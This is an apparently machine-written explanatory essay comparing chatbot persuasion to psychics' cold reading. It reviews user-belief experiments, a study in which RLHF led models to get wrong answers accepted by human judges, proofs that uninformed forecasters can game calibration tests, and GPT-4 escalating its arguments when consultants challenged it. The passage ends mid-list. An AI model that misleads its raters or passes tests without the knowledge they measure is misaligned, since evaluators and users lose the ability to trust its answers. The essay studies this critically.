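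Bjarnason made three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that users themselves supply much of the evidence for a chatbot's intelligence, that the models have no intelligence, and that their training rewards the kind of statement psychics make.

### The argument, step by step

Bjarnason noticed that people who had tried chatbots often said, with awe and dread, that there was really something there. Psychics' clients talk about psychics in much the same way.

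The process begins with people who are already open to believing. Bjarnason thought this described most chatbot users, as it does most people who visit a psychic, because sceptics avoid chatbots or try one once and leave. Publicity then leads users to expect signs of intelligence. Users are also warned that the technology is young and sometimes "hallucinates" (makes things up), which gives them an excuse for its failures, just as cold readers warn their clients that messages may come through imperfectly.

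Many users take the first answer or reword the question until they get what they want, and Bjarnason did not think these people were fooled. Others start a conversation with the model. In Bjarnason's view, its replies are only statistically likely continuations of what the user typed and would suit many other people who typed something similar. The user takes them as thoughtful responses to their own situation, asks more questions, and becomes more convinced with each reply.

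Bjarnason did not accuse AI companies of planning this, and thought developers had probably fooled themselves, like palm readers who come to believe in their own gift. Bjarnason also thought that being clever protects no one, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already believe.

The argument is hard to test by asking people, because an expert's opinion that a model is useful would count as another sign of having been fooled. The same steps could also describe people's experience of a system that really does know things. Enthusiasts try most new technologies first, excuse the early faults, and grow more confident with use.

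Self-selection also matters less than it did in 2023. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. A group that large must include many people who are not especially enthusiastic about AI.

### Fictitious predictions with three labels

Researchers can test the claim about users by giving people predictions that no AI has made. Lee, Amores and colleagues did this with 238 people in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition* (2024). Participants gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. The researchers told them that astrology, personality analysis and an AI system would each use this information to predict their future investing. In fact, the researchers had prepared the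 predictions beforehand, and nothing the participants did affected them.

Each participant read one prediction from each supposed source, in random order. The openings differed, as the astrology one mentioned the Moon and Saturn and the AI one mentioned "digital whispers", but the predictions were essentially the same. A random half read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

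In the researchers' statistical model, women with a bachelor's degree (the reference group) gave a favourable AI prediction a validity rating of 5.10. The rating was 0.66 points lower for astrology and about the same for personality analysis. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower whatever their source, which puts an unfavourable AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. Lee and colleagues concluded that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but this was mainly true of people who received good news.

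Lee (2024) reanalysed the same data in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* and found that participants rated favourable predictions higher on all four measures. Because participants were randomly assigned favourable or unfavourable predictions, this difference in content must have caused the difference in ratings. But if most participants already thought of themselves as rational, the favourable predictions may also have seemed more accurate to them. Research on flattering personality sketches has the same problem.

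People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. After the researchers adjusted for age, personality and other characteristics, each extra point for the astrological prediction went with 0.31 extra points for the AI prediction, and each extra point for the personality analysis went with 0.46. Participants one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. Those whose attitude to AI was one standard deviation more favourable than average rated it about 0.35 points more valid.

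People with a more analytic style of thinking were no more sceptical of the AI prediction. Each extra point on the measure of analytic thinking was associated with a validity rating 0.13 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). This association is not statistically significant, but the interval excludes all but a very small decrease in perceived validity. On this point, the data fit Bjarnason's view that cleverness does not protect people.

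The correlations have simpler explanations than the "rational superstition" that Lee and colleagues see in them. Participants rated essentially the same prediction three times, so anyone who already considered themselves impulsive could reasonably agree with all three versions. Some people also give higher ratings to everything. Either tendency would link belief in astrology with belief in AI even if nobody was superstitious about AI.

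The researchers also write that paranormal beliefs increased belief in the AI predictions, but they only measured paranormal beliefs and did not change them. Their questionnaire came after the predictions and counted belief in God and heaven as paranormal.

Participants had some reason to trust the AI more than astrology. A program might learn something about a person's attitude to risk from ten rounds of an investment game, but not from the positions of the planets. The participants' main mistake was to believe researchers who had lied to them. Since none of the predictions was genuine, the experiment could measure how readily people accept baseless predictions, but not how well they tell good predictions from bad ones.

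### An AI that does nothing

People also expect benefits from an AI that does not exist. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. Some participants believed that an AI was adapting the task to help them, but no one had such help. They expected to do better with the AI, and after finishing the puzzles they still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may be because good puzzle solvers have reason to expect to do well.

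In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower these expectations. The 64 participants in the final sample had to recognise letters that flashed up on a screen. They wore electrodes and believed that an AI would use their stress levels to adjust the pace. Half read that the system was reliable and had improved people's performance, while the other half read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress. Everyone then did the task once with the supposed AI switched on and once with it off.

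Participants' estimates, averaged from before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The negative description made no detectable difference. Their actual accuracy was 90.1 percent with the sham AI and 89.4 percent without it, a difference of about one and a half letters in 200. Participants therefore overestimated the benefit and underestimated their overall accuracy.

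Kloft and colleagues describe these expectations as robust to negative descriptions, but their follow-up suggests that such a description can lower them if people understand it. They gave the negative description to 90 people online, and 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The other 44 expected to get about 20 more letters right with the AI than without it. The 46 expected to get almost the same number right with or without it, though they still thought the AI would make them a little faster.

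Using the sham system also made people more realistic. On a scale where 50 meant the AI would make no difference to their speed, their average rating fell from 62 before the task to 55 afterwards. A psychic's client rarely gets a similar chance to learn from experience.

Neither experiment compared the AI with an equally impressive machine without AI. The sham brain scanners described earlier also changed what people reported about their own minds, so people may respond this way to advanced technology generally.

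Bjarnason thought that users come to sense a mind behind a chatbot's words, but this may not be why they follow its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people how far they thought a language model had various mental capacities, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People were more likely to take the advice if they thought the model more intelligent, and less likely if they thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions. These are correlations, but they suggest that users distinguish between a system that seems to have feelings and one that seems competent.

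### Chatbots as fortune-tellers

Some people use chatbots for fortune-telling. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 people in China who had done so and studied 1,842 online posts and comments. People looking for comfort were the most receptive, while those facing major decisions were more cautious and treated what the AI said as one more opinion.

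Some users repeated a question, often with small changes, until they liked the answer. One business owner said, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." If a user has a 50 percent chance of liking each reading, asking up to five times gives them about a 97 percent chance of getting one they like. That reading is not evidence about the future, because the user would have kept asking if they had disliked it.

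Bjarnason thought that people escape the illusion if they reword their questions and then leave. These users get reassurance by rewording. A client of a human fortune-teller can also go back for another reading, but has to pay for it and face the same person again.

For *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Smith and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people in North America who use AI to help interpret tarot cards. The cards come up at random, so they contain no information about the question, and any connection comes from the interpretation. One participant asked ChatGPT for three alternative interpretations and considered which fitted best, which gave ChatGPT three chances to produce one that seemed to fit. Another thought that the AI's hallucinations might be part of the reading, like a card that falls out of the deck, in which case even a mistake could count as a message.

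But the participants also showed some skepticism. One asked the chatbot to point out blind spots because it could be "a little bit of a yes man". Most worked out their own interpretation before asking for the AI's, although three left all the interpreting to it. Experienced readers were generally more critical of AI than beginners, and worried that relying on it would weaken their intuition.

Someone can use a random card to see a problem from a new angle without accepting a false claim, but treating the reading as evidence is a mistake. One participant seemed to make this mistake. She said that when she and the AI focused on different aspects of a problem, the AI's version was the one that came true.

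Both groups of interviewees had chosen to use AI for divination, so the interviews show how people do this but not how common it is. Other tarot readers seem much less keen on AI. When Prock and colleagues asked the moderators of online communities for permission to advertise their study, 77 percent of the requests got no answer, and 70 percent of the answers were refusals, often because the study involved AI. People who believe in tarot do not always believe in AI, despite the correlations among Lee's participants.

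### Five days with a personalised model

If AI systems convince people the way cold readers do, they should be more convincing when they seem tailored to the user, as horoscopes are. Akbulut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of personalisation in a randomised trial with 992 people. Participants talked with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations, another's had their answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

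Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or think it more competent. At the end, they had to think of unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. The two groups with personalised chatbots did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the third group. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

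After the first day, both groups with personalised chatbots were less willing to follow the advice than the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it has too much information about them too soon. But one of the personalised chatbots had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the difference may instead come from the personalisation instructions that the researchers gave both chatbots.

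All three groups' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose as the days went by, by about half a point in total. The rise fits Bjarnason's claim that belief grows with conversation, but it would also happen if people were learning to get better advice. The trial did not measure whether the advice was good and had no group without a chatbot.

Google DeepMind has an interest in showing that personalised AI is harmless, though the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. The results are some evidence that personal knowledge is less persuasive coming from a chatbot than from a psychic. This may be because a psychic's client cannot see where the knowledge comes from, whereas these participants had typed it in themselves.

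### Why the claim about intelligence fails

Bjarnason concluded that users were imagining the intelligence they saw in chatbots, because language models produce likely text and have nothing that resembles a brain. The other explanation Bjarnason considered was that companies had accidentally created a new kind of mind that worked on unknown principles.

This leaves out the possibility that a system trained to predict text could become good at solving problems, whether or not it has anything like a human mind. In some subjects, a system may have to get the mathematics or logic right to predict the text well. People cannot tell whether an answer is right just from knowing that it is a statistically likely continuation of the question.

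Users' impressions cannot show whether AI systems convince people in the way that psychics do, so the best evidence comes from tests that don't rely on those impressions. The computer program that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unaffected by confident tone and did not fill in gaps. The attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, either recovers the secret keys or fails. A psychic's techniques, such as making general statements and watching the listener's reactions, would not help in either case. These results show that current models have real abilities.

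Bjarnason's argument was already weak in 2023, when models could do much less. Even if people would believe in an ability that wasn't there, that doesn't mean it isn't there. Arthur Lintgen's claim that he could recognise music from the grooves of a record also sounded like a trick, but he passed the test.

The psychology of belief still affects whether people accept answers that nobody can check. A model that can prove a theorem may be unable to usefully explain why a user's marriage is failing. If the user asks, they can judge the answer only by whether it seems to fit and how confident it sounds, like a psychic's client. They may be more easily misled than the client, because the model's real successes in mathematics could make its guesses about their marriage seem more reliable. But someone who has learned to see every answer as a trick will also reject true ones.

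### Does training reward psychic-like answers?

Bjarnason also argues that RLHF, the method of training models on human preferences, rewards answers that sound right. According to Bjarnason, most of the people who rate answers are poorly paid, have no special knowledge of the subject, and lack the time to check facts. The model therefore learns to produce the vague but personal-sounding statements that psychics use, much as cold readers can learn to do.

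Bjarnason offered no measurements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader version of the idea, that training models on human approval makes people more likely to accept their wrong answers. In one kind of task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

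Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about the passages, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the code, with ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more when they were right, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on people's verdicts on similar answers and once on general preferences between chatbots.

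| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Code | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

After RLHF, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment, 23.5 in the second and 18.3 for code. The models hardly became more accurate. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the code.

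After RLHF, the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. For code, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share they misjudged rose by 14.4 points. Since about as many programs were correct as before, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong ones. In the first reading experiment, the judges were mistaken 58.5 percent of the time after RLHF, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

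These results do not show that the models had learned to talk like psychics. Unlike Barnum statements, their wrong answers were specific. In the reading task, the models argued for one particular option, and in the programming task, they wrote programs that tried to solve a particular problem. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the researchers rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

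Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the training may account for much of the effect. They examined the code and found that the reading model had received only the beginning of each passage during training, which they estimated was not enough to work out the answer in about 88 percent of cases. The reward model, the program that stood in for human raters, had not received the passage at all, so it had no way to recognise the right answer. In the code task, the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

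The critics fixed the reading experiment that used general preferences by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer model, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose to more than 70 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

They then removed the text again but kept their other changes. Accuracy fell back almost to the level of guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the changed instructions must also have made a difference.

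Chandna and colleagues did not repair the other two experiments or run a new trial with human judges. Their repaired model was right more often, but people might still accept most of its remaining wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how often that happens in ordinary training.

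Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check a long article for every answer. They said that cutting text is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had neither instructed the models to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. They still described the effect as unintended, but acknowledged that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

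Their reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the reading model. Raters in a hurry may well miss the relevant part of a passage, although even a quick look tells them more than the reward model had to go on. But a developer who wants correct answers has good reason to let the model read the text it is answering questions about, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. Even so, experienced readers who had the passage in front of them and could earn money by being right accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

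The faulty training does resemble a real situation where neither the model nor the rater can find the answer, so training can reward only how convincing a reply sounds. In the repaired experiment, the model could find the answer, the reward model had the text needed to check it, and training made the model more accurate. Neither experiment tested a model that knows the answer but whose raters cannot recognise it.

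## Can an expert who knows nothing pass a test of expertise?

People often approve of wrong answers, so it seems safer to ignore how convincing an expert sounds and compare their predictions with what happens. This works well for definite predictions, but many experts give probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance of rain and it rains, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. A tester needs many forecasts and a rule for deciding whether they fit the outcomes.

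Research on such rules usually involves two kinds of hypothetical expert. An informed expert knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly. An uninformed expert knows nothing about the weather, but knows the rule and wants to pass. A good test should rarely reject an informed expert, whatever the weather, and should usually reject an uninformed one. These two aims conflict for a large class of tests.

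### Simple tests and how to pass them

Suppose a tester asks for one forecast and rejects anyone who gave the actual outcome a probability below 10 percent. An informed expert fails less than one time in ten, because they fail only when an outcome with a true probability below 10 percent happens. But someone who knows nothing can pass every time by saying 50 percent.

The tester might instead check whether the average forecast over many days roughly matches the share of days it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a recipe for passing. The forecaster says 50 percent on the first day, then keeps a running total of the forecasts, counting 50 percent as 0.5. If the total is below the number of rainy days so far, the next forecast is 100 percent, and if it is above, the next forecast is 0 percent. The total always differs from the number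 of rainy days by 0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is off by only half a percentage point, even if every forecast after the first was wrong.

Calibration is a stricter standard, because it compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each probability the forecaster used. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, define it with a score. Suppose that in the first *t* days the forecaster gave a probability of *p* on *n*(*p*) days, and that it rained on a share *r*(*p*) of those days. The score is the sum, over all the values of *p* that the forecaster used, of

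(*n*(*p*) / *t*) × (*r*(*p*) − *p*)².

A forecaster is well calibrated if this score approaches zero as the number of days grows. For example, a forecaster might give a 70 percent chance of rain on 60 days, half of which are rainy, and a 20 percent chance on 40 days, eight of which are rainy. The 20 percent forecasts match how often it rained, so they add nothing to the score. The 70 percent forecasts add 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.7)², so the score is 0.024.

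Calibration tests expose experts who are merely overconfident. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied pundits' predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65 percent probability, but these came true 15 percent of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70 percent probability, and these came true 12 percent of the time.

A calibrated forecaster may know very little. Suppose it rains every other day. The table compares three forecasters by calibration and Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower Brier scores are better.

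| Forecasts | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on rainy days, 10% on dry days | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Foster and Hart (2023) use the first two forecasters to show that calibration does not distinguish perfect knowledge from none. The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful than the second. The Brier score ranks all three sensibly, but using it as a test requires a pass mark, which is hard to choose. If the weather were as random as a coin toss, even an informed expert would score 0.25, and a tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is cannot tell whether 0.25 is a poor score or the best possible.

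### How to be calibrated whatever happens

Always saying 50 percent fails the calibration test if it rains on only 30 percent of days. To be sure of passing, an uninformed expert needs a method that works whatever the weather, and no fixed rule does. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, every forecast misses the outcome by at least 50 percentage points, always in the same direction for a given forecast, so the calibration score never falls below 0.25. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this kind of argument to Putnam in 1963.

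A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by choosing forecasts partly at random. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the weather. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not how today's random choice will turn out. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can almost certainly end up calibrated, whatever Nature does.

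A simple version of the method uses only forecasts that are multiples of 10 percent. The forecaster checks how often it has rained after each one. It cannot have rained less than 0 percent of the time after forecasts of 0 percent, or more than 100 percent of the time after forecasts of 100 percent. So there is either a forecast with no error so far, which the forecaster can use, or two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40 and 50 percent, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.

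The forecaster picks one of the two forecasts at random. If it rains, a forecast of 40 percent makes the record worse and a forecast of 50 percent makes it better, and if it stays dry, the reverse is true. By choosing the forecast with the smaller accumulated error more often, in the right proportion, the forecaster can make the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel out in either weather without knowing any meteorology. The remaining errors become small relative to the growing number of days, and a finer scale of forecasts makes them smaller still.

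A tester could look for patterns that calibration misses. Suppose that the weather always alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who looked only at those days would notice the mistake. In their survey, Foster and Vohra describe a 2003 result showing that a forecaster can pass such tests too. By randomising, the forecaster can be calibrated, in the long run, on every selection of days that a computer program could make from the past record.

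Vovk and Shafer extended the result beyond calibration. They imagined a sceptic who bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply, using a strategy the forecaster knows. By randomizing the forecasts suitably, the forecaster can almost certainly stop the sceptic from growing infinitely rich, whatever the weather turns out to be.

### Sandroni's general argument

In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003), the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a result about all tests of a certain kind, rather than particular tests. For example, if an informed expert would pass a 100-day test at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the true probabilities are, then an uninformed expert can also pass it at least 95 percent of the time. The proof has four steps.

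1. Treat the test as a game. Nature chooses the weather for all 100 days, and the forecaster chooses a method of forecasting. The forecaster wins by passing, and Nature wins if the forecaster fails. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players may choose at random.
2. Suppose that Nature has to go first and announce the odds with which it will choose each possible sequence of weather. The forecaster can use these odds to work out the true chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and report it. That makes the forecaster an informed expert, who passes at least 95 percent of the time.
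3. Apply the minimax theorem. It says that in a zero-sum game of this kind, going first is no disadvantage to a player who can randomise. Since the forecaster can win 95 percent of the time after hearing any plan of Nature's, there must be a single random strategy that wins 95 percent of the time against all of them.
4. The forecaster can use this strategy without knowing what Nature has chosen, and so passes at least 95 percent of the time on every possible sequence of weather.

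John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for games with finitely many strategies. Forecasts can take infinitely many values, so Sandroni used a more general version by the mathematician Ky Fan.

*Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the argument with an example from earlier work by Olszewski and Sandroni. An urn contains balls of up to ten colours in proportions the tester doesn't know, and an expert must name a colour that the tester will not draw. An informed expert knows the proportions and names the rarest colour. In the worst case, all ten colours are equally common and this expert fails 10 percent of the time. An uninformed expert who picks one of the ten colours at random also fails 10 percent of the time, whatever the urn contains. So a tester who must accept that failure rate from the informed expert must accept it from the random guesser too.

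The 95 percent chance of passing is calculated over the forecaster's own random choices. Forecasts that pass may still be far from the true probabilities and useless for planning. The theorem shows only that a successful strategy exists, and finding it may take an enormous amount of calculation.

The result depends on several assumptions. The tester must reach a verdict by a fixed time, judge only the forecasts actually made, and be willing to pass an informed expert whatever the weather. The forecaster must be able to randomise and must know the test. Hiding the test may not be enough to stop an ignorant forecaster, because a tester who picks one of several tests at random has in effect created another test, which the forecaster can pass if they know the odds of each being picked. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy passes all such tests, so a forecaster who cannot guess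 the odds has no guarantee of passing.

When these assumptions hold, an informed expert and a skilled strategist can pass equally often, so a pass does not help the tester tell them apart. A good record can still be evidence against ordinary ignorance, because an uninformed person without a strategy for passing will often fail. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the forecaster is to have prepared such a strategy.

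Fund managers have a strong incentive to prepare for tests of their skill. Foster and Vohra's survey points out that common measures of investment performance assume that returns follow a bell-shaped curve, at least roughly. A manager can use derivatives to produce steady gains with a small chance of a huge loss, and look skilled for years until the loss occurs.

### Asking for the whole theory

One solution is to make experts commit to their predictions further ahead. Before the first day, the expert hands over a complete theory that states the chance of rain after every possible run of weather, instead of giving a forecast each evening. The tester can then use predictions about situations that have not arisen, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after", and may reject the theory before anyone knows tomorrow's weather.

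According to Olszewski and Sandroni, a test can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it rarely rejects informed experts, it uses only the forecasts made so far, and uninformed experts cannot reliably pass it. Shmaya proved that, under very general conditions, uninformed experts can manipulate tests based only on actual forecasts and outcomes, even if the tester can wait forever.

In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of complete theories that rejects the true one with probability zero. Whatever strategy an uninformed expert uses, the expert is certain to fail on some sequences of weather. But they do not claim that such an expert is likely to fail, and they are not confident enough in the test to recommend it.

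Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, also show that an uninformed expert can delay rejection beyond any date chosen in advance, even if the tester sees the whole theory. An expert who needs a reputation for only ten years can choose a strategy that will probably avoid rejection for that long. Many real experts could not supply a complete theory anyway. A good weather forecaster may know the probabilities for tomorrow's weather without knowing those for every possible future.

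### Ruling out some answers in advance

Testers can also stop promising to pass every informed expert. They could accept only theories whose forecasts are often well away from 50 percent, and pass an expert only if the actual weather was much more likely under the theory than under coin tossing. Suppose an expert gives 90 percent to one outcome each day for 20 days. If the expert is right on 18 days, the record is about 1,570 times more likely under the forecasts than under coin tossing. If the expert is right on only ten, it is about 27,000 times less likely. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, with enough days, a test of this kind rarely rejects an informed expert whose theory is allowed, and that no uninformed expert can be sure of passing. But the tester also rejects honest experts whenever the true probabilities are close to 50 percent.

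Colin Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009) describes a test in which the tester also makes forecasts, starting with beliefs about which processes are likely and updating them day by day. An expert passes by assigning higher probability to the actual outcomes than the tester did, while continuing to disagree with the tester by enough. Without the requirement to disagree, an uninformed expert could gamble until they were ahead and then copy the tester's forecasts forever. According to the tester's beliefs, an uninformed expert is certain to fail in the long run.

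An informed expert fails this test if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help. This false rejection does little harm, because a tester who has already learned the probabilities has little use for the expert. A more serious problem is that the guarantee depends on the tester's initial beliefs, which may be wrong. A complete novice may have no sensible beliefs to start from.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an exact answer to how much a tester has to rule out when the test ends in finite time. An observer who considers all the allowed theories possible could average their predictions. Testing works if, for some way of weighting the theories, this average is very different from the prediction of every allowed theory. If one of the allowed theories matches the average, an uninformed expert can announce that theory.

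### Comparing several experts

A second expert can help a tester who knows nothing about the subject. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which compares each expert's forecasts with what happened, separately for each forecast the other experts made. Suppose it rains every other day. Ann says 50 percent every day, while Ben correctly says 100 percent on rainy days and 0 percent on dry ones. Ann is calibrated on her own, because it rains on half the days. But it always rains on the days when Ben says 100 percent, so her 50 percent is wrong on those days. Ann could avoid this only by anticipating what Ben will say.

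Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's test compares experts by the probability each one's forecasts gave to what actually happened. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) explains that if one of two experts is informed, either the test identifies that expert or the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed expert's. The second case does little harm to someone who only wants good forecasts.

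Both methods work only if somebody knows the truth. If neither expert does, both can pass a comparative test without coordinating, according to later work by Olszewski and Sandroni that Foster and Vohra describe. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that a comparative test that never ranks the wrong expert higher must sometimes be inconclusive.

### Limits on computation

An uninformed expert may be unable to carry out the strategy that exists according to the minimax theorem. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra used this in a test that is quick to run but very hard to cheat. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, the test treats the record of outcomes as a code for a large number followed by a list of its factors. If the list is correct, the tester fails anyone who had not given it a high probability. To be sure of passing, an uninformed expert would have to find the factors, which is far harder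 than checking them.

This protects a tester only against forecasters with limited computing power. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be wary when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. That is roughly the situation when a person with a spreadsheet judges an AI system.

### Rewards and fines

A tester could try to deter uninformed experts instead of detecting them. Suppose the tester with the urn pays 100 to anyone who names a colour and fines them 1,000 if that colour comes up. An informed expert facing ten equally common colours expects to break even, and so does an uninformed expert who picks at random. Any payment large enough to attract every informed expert will therefore attract uninformed ones too. Larger fines don't help, because the payment has to rise with them.

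Whitmeyer and Zhang found that fines can deter uninformed experts if informed experts are able to learn more. In their example there are two possible outcomes. The expert receives 250 for predicting which one will not happen, and pays a fine of 600 if it does. An informed expert who is undecided can spend 50 on a clue that is right three times out of four. The expected fine is then 150, so the expert expects to earn 250 − 50 − 150 = 50. An uninformed expert cannot get the clue and can do no better than toss a coin. They would expect to lose 50, so they stay away.

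Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, have experts compete instead. The tester pays each expert according to how far their Brier score beats their rival's, plus a small fixed sum. Informed experts always expect to gain. Uninformed experts refuse the contract if they fear that the rival might know the truth, even if the tester will see only one outcome. But two uninformed experts who give identical forecasts get equal scores, so both collect the fixed sum.

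All these schemes assume that uninformed experts are extremely cautious and judge an offer by its worst case. A bold charlatan may accept anyway.

### What this means for testing AI

An AI system can do well on a test known in advance without having the knowledge the test was meant to measure. For example, developers can build in calibration separately. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* presents a method that guarantees calibrated forecasts however the data change, which makes uncertainty estimates more trustworthy when conditions shift. The method can also correct an existing forecaster without making its predictions worse. But the guarantee holds even if the original forecaster knew little, so calibration alone is weak evidence of the forecaster's knowledge.

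Calibration also differs from discrimination between right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and says each time that it is 70 percent sure. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which 300 answers to reject. A model could learn to do this if its training rewarded only calibration.

Comparing AI systems helps only if their errors differ. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may make the same errors and give nearly identical forecasts. They would then resemble the pair of uninformed experts who both collect the fixed sum.

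The impossibility results do not apply to most factual questions, which have fixed answers. Sandroni's tester has to pass an honest expert who says 50 percent every day, because the weather might really be that random. A chemistry tester doesn't have to pass someone who answers that way, because an expert should know whether a compound dissolves in water. Saying 50 percent to 20 such yes-or-no questions may be perfectly calibrated, but it earns no credit from a tester who counts correct answers. Guessing at random gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The blind tests of mediums and astrologers also relied on fixed answers, so the claimants could not be sure of passing by choosing at random.

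A tester can also use fixed answers to discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only for someone more than 75 percent likely to be right. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions would lose an average of one point per question.

This kind of test requires answers that the tester knows or can check. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, can extend it to some answers that the tester could not have found alone. When forecasting elections, wars or the economy, as with the weather, even a perfect expert may be able to give only probabilities. For such forecasts, a tester can learn more by comparing an AI system's Brier score with those of independent forecasters on the same questions than by checking the system's calibration.

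## What happens when people question the AI itself?

Few people will score hundreds of an AI system's forecasts before relying on it. Most ask it for reasons or ask whether it is sure, as they would with a doctor or a mechanic. Such questions can work on people, because someone who is bluffing may hesitate, contradict themselves or run out of things to say. But a language model can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer within seconds. Whatever caused the mistake may also distort the defence, because both come from the same source.

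A model's defence of its answers is informative only if it defends right answers differently from wrong ones. A model that always backs down when challenged is therefore as uninformative as one that never does. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user challenges every one. If the model stands by 95 percent of both the right and the wrong answers, 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones remain, so the share that is right is still 80 percent. If it instead withdraws half of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones, 76 right answers and 10 wrong ones remain, and 88 percent are right.

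### The consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues, examined what happened when management consultants challenged an AI's advice. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and focused on 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions, for example by asking it to justify them or pointing out inconsistencies.

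GPT-4's replies escalated in three ways:

1. It first produced more statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion.
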